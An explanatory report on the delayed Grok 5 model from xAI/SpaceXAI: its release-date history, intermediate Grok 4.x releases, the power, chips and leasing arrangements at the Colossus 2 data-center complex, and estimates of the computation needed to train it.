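# Grok 5 and its planned training on xAI's Colossus 2 cluster

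## What is Grok 5, and when was it supposed to arrive?

Grok is both a chatbot and the family of large language models that run it. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, develops both and offers them on X, his social network. Grok 5 is the next full generation of the model. Musk began promising it in August 2025, and that November he described it as having about 6 trillion parameters, twice the figure he gave for its predecessors. xAI had not released it as of December 7, 2026. The company trains it at Colossus 2, a complex of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, where rival AI companies also rent chips.

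SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. The new name was in general use by August, appearing in both Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* (2026) and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). On its August 4 earnings call, SpaceX (2026) called this line of business its AI segment, but in October Rogers (2026), in *SpaceX’s AI segment now drives more than half its revenue*, reported the growth of its "Super Intelligence" revenue. This label is weak evidence that SpaceXAI itself has been renamed again, because the segment also includes advertising and subscriptions on X, and Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, lists computing leases among the main sources of its growth. Many outlets still wrote xAI, including EconoTimes in *Musk Says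 Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), and xAI remains the most convenient name for the company before and after the purchase.

### What it means to train such a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a small unit that is often a word or part of a word. Software can also split pictures, sound and video into tokens. The model's calculations depend on its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Model size usually means the total number of parameters, which is the figure Musk quotes.

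The total parameter count can mislead because very large models commonly use a design called mixture of experts. This design splits much of the network into many separate blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are its active parameters, and their number, not the total, determines how much computation the token requires. Two models with 6 trillion parameters can therefore differ severalfold in the computation needed to train them. Grok 5's active parameter count is unknown. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), noted on December 7 that xAI had not officially published that figure, the final total, or the amount of computation.

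Training happens in stages. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of data. After each batch of predictions, the software compares them with the tokens that actually followed and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more likely. This produces a base model (or foundation model), which contains a great deal of knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate a smaller set of worked examples. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more frequent. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used.

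"In training" can mean any of these stages, from the first day of pre-training to the last week of reinforcement learning. People at xAI and SpaceX have been describing Grok 5 that way for more than a year.

### The dates

The promises do not all deserve the same weight. Musk made the earliest ones in posts on X in August 2025. In November he told investors at the annual conference of the investment firm Baron Capital that training was under way. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that he promised a launch in early 2026. 新智元 dates the talk to November 14 and gives the deadline as the first quarter.

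The best-documented date comes from SpaceX's August 2026 earnings call, held after the company had gone public. According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk said that Grok 5 "should be out before the end of this year", though the call had opened with the customary warning that results could differ materially from forecasts. Musk gave the latest date in an offhand reply on X on November 10. A user had asked whether Grok 4.8, a smaller model then in development, could beat Anthropic's rival model, Claude Opus 5.5. He said it could not, but that Grok 5 should, perhaps in another two or three months.

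| Date of the statement | What Musk or his companies said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Musk: training will start in September 2025 | By mid-November 2025 Musk was describing the model as in training |
| August 2025 | Musk: release before the end of 2025 | No release |
| November 14, 2025 | Musk at the Baron conference: release in early 2026 (IBTimes UK) or the first quarter (新智元) | No release |
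| January 2026 | xAI: Grok 5 is in training | No release in the months that followed |
| May 2026 | SpaceX, in the filing for its share offering: Grok 5 is in training at Colossus 2 | SpaceX went public; the model did not appear |
| August 4, 2026 | Musk on the earnings call, as SpaceX transcribed it: release before the end of 2026 | Unreleased on December 7, with just over three weeks left |
| November 10, 2026 | Musk on X, as 新智元 reported: perhaps two or three months more | Runs to between January 10 and February 10, 2027 |

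Musk has given four release dates for Grok 5, each no more than about five months away when he gave it. Between August 2025 and November 2026, the expected release slipped by twelve to thirteen months, from the end of December 2025 to January or February 2027. The expected wait therefore shortened by an average of a few days a month. The wait implied by the November estimate is shorter than the earlier ones, which is a modest sign of convergence.

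Whether Musk has given up the 2026 deadline is less clear than the table suggests. Taken literally, two or three months from November 10 falls in the new year, but he was answering a question about overtaking a particular competitor. Both statements would hold if Grok 5 came out in the last days of December and overtook Opus 5.5 some weeks later, after more reinforcement learning. His reply on X was too loosely worded to support a much firmer conclusion.

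### What xAI released instead

While Grok 5 slipped, xAI brought out a series of intermediate models, all much smaller than 6 trillion parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Timing Musk gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Private testing announced June 28, 2026 | Released in July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 2 trillion | Around August 7; on August 4, "probably next week" | Released August 12, 2026 |
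| Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Three or four weeks after August 4; later, September 12 | Released between mid-September and October 24, 2026 |
| Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | Pre-training to end in the week of September 14 | In reinforcement learning on November 10; several versions still in beta on December 7 |

Grok 4.5 is built on a base model that xAI calls V9. IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) quotes Musk's announcement that V9 had 1.5 trillion parameters and that xAI had added data from Cursor, an AI coding assistant, in supplemental training. The model then serving users on X, v8-small, had half a trillion parameters, about a third as many as V9.

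These numbers look odd next to the ones Musk gave at the Baron conference. He said there that Grok 5's 6 trillion parameters would be double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for each. If so, Grok 4.5 was half the size of Grok 4, and Grok 4.8 is also smaller than Grok 4. Later versions are therefore not always larger, possibly because smaller models are cheaper to run and quicker to retrain. At 6 trillion parameters, Grok 5 would be 2.4 times the size of Grok 4.8.

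The intermediate models also help test Musk's forecasts, since their dates were only weeks away and nearly all have now passed. His forecasts for Grok 4.6 were close. At the end of July he expected it around August 7, as Mullick (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*. A week later he said it would come the following week, and it was released on August 12. His forecasts for Grok 4.7 were less accurate. He first said three or four weeks from August 4, which meant the end of August or September 1. He then gave September 12, missed it, and said the model needed a few more days, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026). By October 24, EconoTimes was listing Grok 4.7 among xAI's recent launches.

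Grok 4.8 has taken longer still. IT之家 reported in mid-September that Musk expected it to finish training that week and move into reinforcement learning. On November 10, eight weeks later, he announced that it had entered reinforcement learning after pre-training. Either pre-training overran considerably or the model had already spent much of the autumn in reinforcement learning. EconoTimes treats the announcement as marking a new phase, which makes an overrun more likely. Musk planned to give a limited group of users access later that week, but conceded that the model in its current state did not impress him.

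He had promised more frequent releases than this. In late June, IANS reported, he said that models "completely trained from scratch" would appear every month for the rest of the year, and on the August call he said he expected the pace of development to "improve dramatically". A monthly schedule from July to December would have produced six models. By early December there had been three releases and a beta, and it is generous to count each of them as a wholly new model.

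Grok 4.8's slow progress suggests that Grok 5 may miss its current date. Musk's original schedule had Grok 4.8's pre-training ending by about September 20, and the model was still in beta eleven weeks after that. If Grok 5 needs at least as long between the end of pre-training and release, its pre-training would have to have ended by late November for a release by February 10. Musk's progress report of November 10 was about Grok 4.8. In September he also spoke of a Grok 4.9 between Grok 4.8 and Grok 5, as IT之家 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Unless xAI skips Grok 4.9 or works on it and Grok 5 at the same time, two or three months looks short for Grok 5.

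### Why the dates moved

Musk has given several reasons for delay, though the most specific ones concern the intermediate models and reach Grok 5 only by inference.

The most substantial is a rewrite of xAI's software. On November 10 he called it one reason that Grok 4.8 had taken longer. EconoTimes reported that xAI had replaced two widely used tools, JAX and SGLang, with its own systems in C and C++. JAX is a Google library that lets researchers write a model's mathematics in Python and compiles it into instructions for the chips. SGLang is an open-source engine for running models at speed. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training, depends heavily on this kind of engine because the model has to write many attempts for a grader to score. Faster generation produces more attempts from the same chips. However, engineers must first rebuild everything the old tools did, and a subtle error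 can spoil a long run before anyone notices it.

According to 新智元, this work spans six to eight months and covers the whole process, from training through reinforcement learning to running the finished model. Some of the engineers involved had written software for SpaceX's Starlink satellite network and Starship rocket. Musk expects the benefits to appear gradually in new models.

The timing limits how much of the delay the rewrite can explain. Counting back six to eight months from November 10 puts its start between March and May 2026, when the 2025 deadline had already passed and the first-quarter one was passing. The work may have begun earlier, since xAI was already using the new C++ software to train Grok 4.8 by mid-September, so at least part of it was in use over the summer. If the work began around the turn of the year, it could plausibly explain why Grok 5 missed the first quarter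 of 2026, but not why it missed 2025. The simplest explanation for that first miss is probably that the date was never realistic. Musk was promising a finished model within about four months of the planned start of training, and the model was to be twice the size of anything xAI had said it had built.

In March 2026, a month after the purchase, Musk said that xAI was being rebuilt. His remark fits the lower end of the range for the start of the software work, but it was about the whole company and doesn't show how much time was lost. He has also admitted that an earlier base model had defects. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can compensate for a weak base model only up to a point, after which the developer has to repeat pre-training, the longest stage. The team did similar corrective work in the autumn, when it extensively revised its examples for supervised fine-tuning.

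The delay to Grok 4.7 had a narrower cause, a problem in its reinforcement learning. Developers often subtract points from the score of a long answer to keep the model from rambling and to save computing time. In Grok 4.7 this penalty was probably too heavy, IT之家 reported. Short answers scored well even when the task needed a long one, so the model stopped working on hard problems too early and skipped careful checking of its work. Fixing this means changing the scoring and rerunning part of the reinforcement learning, which could explain a delay of days or weeks but not a year.

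Other likely causes are inferred from what xAI was doing at the time. One is that xAI may have changed its plan for the model after training began. According to 新智元, Musk disclosed on April 8, 2026 that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. The model described as "in training" in November 2025 may not be the same network as the one described that way in May 2026. If xAI restarted the run with new software or at a different size, much of the earlier work would have been wasted, and outsiders would still have heard only that the model was "in training".

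The training data also changed. On the August call, Musk said Grok 5 would incorporate all the data SpaceX has produced in about 25 years, which he expected to make Grok "by far the best engineer". By then, he had been saying for nine months that the model was in training. Adding data like this does not require a restart, as xAI showed when it added the Cursor data to Grok 4.5 in a supplemental round. But collecting decades of engineering records, cleaning them and formatting them for a model takes time at any stage of training.

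Competition for chips may also have delayed Grok 5. In the second half of 2026, xAI trained four intermediate models at Colossus 2 or its sister sites, each with its own reinforcement learning, while Anthropic rented capacity in the same buildings. How much this delayed Grok 5 depends on the size of the site and the share xAI kept for itself.

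## How large is Colossus 2, and how much of it can Grok 5 use?

By the middle of 2026, Colossus 2 held roughly 440,000 Nvidia AI chips, and its computing equipment could draw a little under a gigawatt of electricity. A gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. Grok 5 can use at most the part of Colossus 2 that xAI does not rent out. xAI has not published the size of that part, but its customers' contracts and SpaceX's figures for total capacity narrow it down somewhat.

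### What "one gigawatt" can mean

The narrowest measure covers only the chips and their servers. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 ahead of the company's share offering, calls this measure Nameplate Compute Draw. It is the number of GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) installed at the end of a quarter, multiplied by the "all-in power draw" of each. It excludes cooling, lighting and losses in power distribution. It also measures installed capacity, not actual consumption, so it fully counts chips that haven't been switched on yet.

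IT power is slightly broader than server power because it includes the electricity that all the computing equipment can draw, including networking. The research group Epoch AI's estimates of IT power for Colossus 2 are about 14% higher than the server power that SpaceX gives (*Colossus 2*, last updated August 12, 2026).

Total facility power includes cooling and other overhead and is typically about 1.3 times IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A site with a gigawatt of total facility power therefore has about 770 MW of IT power. At Colossus 2's ratio of server power to IT power, about 675 MW of that would go to servers.

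Cooling capacity is how much heat the site can remove. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center can't run for long above its cooling capacity, although it may run well below it. Outsiders can't see the chips, but they can estimate this limit from satellite images of the chillers and fans, which stand outdoors.

Epoch AI identifies and measures cooling equipment in satellite and aerial images, estimates how much heat it can remove, and uses that to estimate the power of the computers inside the data center. In September 2025, for example, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 and estimated that they could support 200 MW. The group then checks its estimates against permits, company disclosures and, for this site, drone images. The method is better at setting an upper limit than at showing what is running, because new fans may not be connected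 yet and some cooling equipment may be there only as a backup.

### The build-out

Land clearing for Colossus 2 began in February 2025. The table lists the clusters that SpaceX described in its filing, with Epoch AI's dates and power estimates.

| Date | Chips added | Server power added, from SpaceX | Total IT power, from Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
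| By April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 490 MW |
| By June 15, 2026 | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | 946 MW |
| February 2027, projected | Not given | Not given | 1,531 MW |

GB200 and GB300 are two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell hardware. Strictly, each name refers to a module that combines two GPUs with a conventional processor, which could make the chip counts ambiguous by a factor of two. But SpaceX's figures come to about 1.9 or 2 kilowatts per "processor", which is about right for a single GPU with its share of the server, so the 440,000 are almost certainly individual GPUs. Epoch AI rates them as equal to 1.1 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips in 8-bit arithmetic, and estimates the site's capital cost at $35.8 billion.

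xAI did build quickly. SpaceX gives 91 days for bringing the first cluster online and 64 days for the second, and compares this with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. The comparison flatters xAI, however. At least six months passed between the first land clearing and the start of the first cluster, so the 91 days must run from some later point, and xAI also started with an existing building.

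The June 2026 step is less certain than the two before it. In its June 1 filing, SpaceX said it expected to bring those 220,000 chips online. Epoch AI concluded that they had arrived by mid-June because the site had enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both figures are a little below its headline estimate of 946 MW, so a range of 850 to 950 MW is a safer estimate of the site's capacity.

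SpaceX's later figures support the estimate. Nameplate draw across all its data centers was 1.0 GW at the end of March. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reported from the August earnings call that it was 1.4 GW at the end of June. The increase of about 400 MW matches the expansion planned for Colossus 2.

SpaceX told investors on the same call that it expected to pass 2 GW by the end of the year. That requires at least 600 MW of additional servers in six months. Epoch AI expected the next large expansion of Colossus 2, a third building, in late February 2027, and estimated that it would add 585 MW of IT power, or a little over 500 MW of servers. Even if xAI finished the building two months early, SpaceX would need some capacity from elsewhere.

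Some may come from two more sites in Southaven. On November 5, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) quoted a post in which Musk said that one, Gun Range, was on track to operate by the end of November and the other, Spam, in December. Both will belong to Colossus 2, so the complex may already have outgrown the August estimate. Musk gave no power figure for either site in that post.

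### The gigawatt dispute of January 2026

In January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI objected that its satellite images showed cooling for only about 350 MW.

Musk's claim does not hold for Colossus 2 on any measure. Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power that month at 239 MW, with only the first cluster running. Even if xAI had already installed the whole second cluster and was waiting to turn it on, the site would have had 430 MW of servers, 490 MW of IT power and perhaps 640 MW of total facility power. Air-cooled equipment works better in winter, but cold weather is very unlikely to have nearly tripled its capacity.

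SpaceX's filing contains a more defensible version of the claim. It reports 1.0 GW of nameplate draw on March 31, 2026, for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined. The two clusters then online at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW. The other 570 MW or so must have been at Colossus 1, apart from any chips that xAI had installed at Colossus 2 but not yet brought online. SpaceX also describes Colossus 2 as part of a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". The filing's glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" as designed for approximately one gigawatt or more, but doesn't define "coherent", which in this context usually means that the chips can work together on one job. Having a gigawatt of chips across two sites doesn't show that xAI has ever trained one model on all of them.

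Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. In November 2025, it projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1 GW of total facility power in February 2026 and be the most powerful AI data center of the year, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Applying the group's usual factor of 1.3 to its later estimates gives about 310 MW of facility power in January, 640 MW in early April and 1,230 MW in mid-June. The site probably crossed a gigawatt between April and June, two to four months later than projected. But Epoch AI's figure was a forecast, which it corrected when new images came in, while Musk claimed to be describing the site as it stood that day.

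### Where the electricity comes from

xAI was able to build this fast largely because it did not wait for the electricity grid. It put gas turbines in Southaven, just across the state line from the Memphis buildings, possibly to get faster approval, as Epoch AI suggests. SpaceX confirms that both Colossus sites came online almost entirely on power generated on site.

Many of those turbines had no air permit. In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) showed the Southaven turbines in operation and reported that running them violated federal rules. In March, Mississippi regulators granted a permit for 41 turbines, and opponents appealed. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) used regulators' emails to count 59 unpermitted turbines. At the end of that month, xAI agreed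 with the state's environmental regulator to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026) reported. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney) reported that dozens were still powering the site's expansion in September.

The removal agreement covers only the temporary turbines. The appeal concerns the 41 permitted turbines, which matter more in the long run because SpaceX expects a dedicated gas plant to be Colossus 2's main power source, with the grid as a supplement.

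The removal deadline is also close to Musk's current expected release date for Grok 5, so xAI needs replacement power soon. On November 29, Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 at 500 kilovolts to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplies the region. He said this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). For comparison, all of Memphis uses around two gigawatts at peak. The line's voltage does not by itself show how much power TVA has agreed to deliver.

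TVA welcomed SpaceX publicly, and Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) treated the connection as complete, but Musk's own wording, "connecting" and "will provide", leaves the timing open. TVA has given no megawatt figure or date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). The gigawatt figure so far comes only from Musk. If he is right, the new line could replace the temporary turbines and probably leave some power for expansion.

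Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reported that a July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks at the site, which are batteries about the size of shipping containers. Batteries are especially useful for AI training because thousands of chips start and pause their calculations together, which makes power demand rise and fall within seconds. But batteries only store energy, so they can't replace the turbines for long.

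### What is left for Grok 5

SpaceX now rents out AI chips on a large scale. In April 2026 it agreed to provide computing capacity to Cursor, and in May it signed agreements giving Anthropic access to about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic began using Colossus 2 in June.

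Google followed that month, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Its contract reportedly covers 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month, from October 2026 to June 2029. Early in the third quarter, SpaceX signed another $6.7 billion of six-month cloud contracts that ramp up from October, according to Dolphin Research's record of the August call, *SpaceX (Trans)* (2026). The customers are not named in the record.

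Anthropic's share of Colossus 2 is uncertain because SpaceX gives only the total number of chips Anthropic rents across the two sites. Anthropic pays about $3,800 a month per GPU, while Google pays about $8,400. Google may have signed at a worse moment, but the simplest explanation is that many of Anthropic's chips are older, cheaper ones at Colossus 1, which opened with about 100,000 H100s and has grown since. If Anthropic rents 100,000 chips there, it has 225,000 at Colossus 2, about half of what the site held in June. That number falls if it rents more at Colossus 1.

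A rough budget for the whole company avoids this problem. SpaceX's figures imply about 1.3 kilowatts per H100 and 2 kilowatts per GB300. The prices Anthropic and Google pay give a range for the number of chips corresponding to the $6.7 billion.

| Use | GPUs | Estimated server power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 325,000 | 420 to 650 MW |
| Google | About 110,000 | About 220 MW |
| Six-month contracts from October 2026 | Perhaps 130,000 to 290,000 | 270 to 580 MW |
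| Left for xAI and Cursor, if SpaceX reaches 2 GW | Perhaps 275,000 to 545,000 | 550 to 1,090 MW |

By these estimates, rented capacity totals between about 0.9 and 1.45 GW, though the range for the short contracts is especially uncertain. SpaceX had 1.4 GW at the end of June, so without new buildings, its customers could have taken between two-thirds and practically all of its computing power by the end of the year. The amount left for Grok 5 therefore depends heavily on whether the expansion is on schedule.

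Grok 5 doesn't get all the capacity in the last row, because xAI also needs chips to train its intermediate models and to run the finished ones. About 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, and xAI's image and video system produced an average of about 10 billion images and more than 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter. Cursor also needs capacity, which counts as internal use now that SpaceX has bought the company. Some of Cursor's share may help Grok indirectly, because the original agreement included joint work on improving xAI's models.

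SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and the Anthropic agreements. It said this before the Google deal and the six-month contracts, and the amount it needs depends on how many models it chooses to train and how quickly. Reports in November 2026 said that Musk had asked engineers to justify the chips they were using. If accurate, the reports suggest that computing capacity inside xAI had become scarce, though Musk may only have wanted to cut waste.

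Renting out chips brings in revenue that xAI would give up if it took them back for Grok 5. SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of about $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $7.7 billion on capital projects. At the full rate, Anthropic alone pays $3.75 billion a quarter. Gerut reported that the AI segment's revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion by the third quarter, so Anthropic's full fee would account for about half of it.

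xAI can take chips back, but slowly. The original filing of May 20, which Willison (2026) quoted, allowed either side to end the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice. The June amendment added an initial three-month period before that right begins, and SpaceX presents the arrangement as a way to reclaim capacity for its own projects if needed. The initial period has passed. If SpaceX had given notice on December 7, 2026, Anthropic's chips would have come back in early March 2027, about a month after the end of the window that Musk most recently gave for Grok 5.

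## How much computation would training Grok 5 take?

Training Grok 5 probably takes between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. All of Colossus 2, as it stood in April 2026, could have done that in between six days and two months. The range is wide because xAI has not disclosed the model's active parameter count or the amount of training data, which largely determine how much computation pre-training takes.

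### What Musk has said about its size

Musk gave a figure of 6 trillion parameters for Grok 5 in November 2025, but the model could be larger. His post of April 8, 2026 listed seven models training at Colossus 2: an image and video model called Imagine V2, two variants with 1 trillion parameters, two with 1.5 trillion, one with 6 trillion and one with 10 trillion. The post appears in Band Protocol's *Elon Musk SpaceXAI Colossus 2*, a collection of popular posts about the site.

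The list has been a poor guide to xAI's releases. One of the 1.5-trillion variants may well have become the base of Grok 4.5, which is that size. But Grok 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 have between 2 and 2.5 trillion parameters, and the list has no models in that range. xAI must have started those models later or enlarged ones it was already training, and it could do the same with Grok 5. Outsiders also disagree about which of the seven was Grok 5. *Hyper Scaling AI Large Language Models* (alby13, 2026), a blog post written with the help of AI, assumes it was the 10-trillion model, while a post in Band Protocol's collection predicts 6 trillion.

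In its June 2026 filing, SpaceX said only that it expected its next-generation models to "scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". Grok 4.8 would already fit that description, so the filing does little to confirm the 6 trillion figure.

Even 6 trillion parameters may no longer be unusual. According to alby13, Musk in April put Anthropic's Claude Opus at about 5 trillion parameters and its smaller Claude Sonnet at about 1 trillion. These figures come from a competitor and may be wrong.

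### From parameters to FLOP

A standard rule of thumb gives the computation for pre-training:

**Pre-training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per active parameter for each training token. To predict the next token, the chips multiply each active parameter by an incoming value and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Learning from the prediction takes about four more, because the chips trace the error back through the network and calculate a correction for each parameter. The rule leaves out some smaller calculations, such as comparing the tokens in a long passage with one another.

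The total parameter count doesn't appear in the formula, though in an ordinary design it sets an upper limit on the active parameters. Some newer designs can exceed that limit. For example, 新智元 reported that GLM-5.4, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, runs some of its layers repeatedly, so their parameters count more than once per token. Nothing suggests that Grok 5 works this way.

The number of tokens is just as uncertain. Musk wants Grok 5 to handle text, images, video and audio from the start. Video can produce a huge number of tokens, depending on how finely the software divides it.

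### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, and none of the assumptions about the model's design or data comes from xAI. Suppose Grok 5 has 6 trillion total parameters and trains on 50 trillion tokens.

This calculation uses Colossus 2 as it was in April 2026, when Epoch AI estimates it had the equivalent of 556,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Developers often train with more precise 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at half that speed, or about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At 35% of the 16-bit maximum, the cluster would do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

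| Active parameters | Share of the total | Pre-training compute | Time on the whole April cluster | Time on a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 1 in 30 | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4 days | 14 days |
| 600 billion | 1 in 10 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 11 days | 43 days |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 6 | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 18 days | 72 days |
| 6 trillion | All | 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 108 days | About 430 days |

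Training on twice as many tokens would double all these times. The larger cluster of June 2026 would halve them, and 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve them again.

A "dense" model, which uses all 6 trillion parameters for every token, would be a strange choice. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that matching a model that uses one parameter in eight would take a dense model about three times as much compute, and matching one that uses one in thirty would take about six times as much. xAI's first model, Grok-1, was already a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the company has known about this advantage for years. The bottom row is therefore useful mainly as an upper limit.

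One trillion active parameters is closer to what a developer might choose. A contributor to *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions*, another LessWrong discussion, calls about 1 trillion "compute optimal" for the clusters of late 2025. With the same amount of computation, a larger model would be trained on too little data, and a smaller one would have too little capacity to make good use of the data. Both LessWrong estimates are based on outsiders' reasoning about what laboratories ought to do, and xAI may have chosen fewer active parameters to make Grok 5 cheaper to run.

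### Working back from "two months"

Musk also said in April that pre-training the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about two months, according to alby13. At the speed assumed above, the whole April cluster would perform 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 60 days, and a quarter of it would perform 2.5 × 10²⁶. With 50 trillion training tokens, the whole cluster could train a model with 3.3 trillion active parameters in that time, and a quarter of it could train one with about 830 billion.

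Training a dense 10-trillion-parameter model on the same data would need 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This would take the entire cluster six months, and the cluster was training six other models at the time. If Musk's figure of two months was about right, the model almost certainly used only a fraction of its parameters for each token, or trained on much less data. A 6-trillion-parameter model with the same proportion of active parameters, data and chips would take about 36 days.

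The two months must have been an estimate for a run that went well. The 10-trillion-parameter model was in training by April 8, so its pre-training should have ended by about June 8. Six months later, xAI still hadn't released a model of that size. The company may have moved chips to other models, stopped the run or been disappointed by the result.

One post that Band Protocol collected puts the cost of the 10-trillion-parameter model at more than $1.5 billion. It gives no calculation, but two months on the whole April cluster would be 800 million H100-hours, or $1.6 billion at $2 an hour. The post therefore seems to attribute the cost of the entire site to one model. If the model used a quarter of the chips, it would cost about $400 million.

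### Grok 4 and the competition

Grok 4 is a better-documented comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, and cost $490 million. Epoch based these figures on xAI's disclosures about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up training for Grok 4. It calculated the electricity from the chips' maximum power, adjusting for other equipment, cooling and the chips usually drawing less than that maximum.

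Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways and got $490 million each time. One method used rental prices of about $2 per H100-hour, and the other used the depreciation of purchased hardware plus electricity. Both methods depend on the same number of chip-hours, which Epoch AI warns is very uncertain, so their agreement provides only limited support for the result.

In the worked example, pre-training with 1 trillion active parameters takes 240 million H100-hours, almost the same as the 246 million estimated for Grok 4. With 600 billion active parameters, it takes 144 million H100-hours, which would cost about $290 million at the same price. The Grok 4 estimate covers all of training, while the example covers only pre-training. Even so, Grok 5 could have twice as many parameters as Grok 4 without needing more computation to pre-train. The same computation would also use less electricity, because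 Colossus 2's newer chips need about 0.9 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent, against 1.4 in the Grok 4 calculation. At that rate, 246 million H100-hours would take about 190 GWh.

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI lists it as the largest known training run. Given the estimated chip-hours, that total implies that the chips averaged 57% of their maximum 16-bit speed, which is high for a cluster of this size. At 35%, the same chip-hours would produce only 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI may have done part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or the estimate of FLOP or chip-hours may be wrong.

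Competitors have probably trained models with more computation than Grok 4, but they have not published the figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and possibly also OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Using that much computation to train Grok 5 would take 78 days on the April cluster or 39 days on the June cluster.

Keeping up with the long-term trend would be much harder. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Extending that growth from Grok 4's release in July 2025 gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for December 2026. If every chip at Colossus 2 had only trained models from mid-November 2025 to December 7, 2026, the total would be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the speed assumed here. A Grok 5 on the trend would have used more than 60% of that total. xAI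 was also training other models, serving users and renting chips to customers, so Grok 5 very likely falls below the trend. Heavy use of 8-bit arithmetic would weaken this argument, since it could almost double the amount of computation the site can do.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes two operations per active parameter per token, and is then trained on them, which takes about six. Each token used in both steps therefore takes a third more computation than a token of pre-training. With 600 billion active parameters, the model would have to generate and be trained on about 37.5 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning used as much computation as pre-training.

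Generating answers takes longer than the operation count implies, because the model writes each answer one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The model's total size also starts to matter here. At one byte per parameter, a single copy of a 6-trillion-parameter model takes up 6 terabytes, more than the combined memory of twenty of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs.

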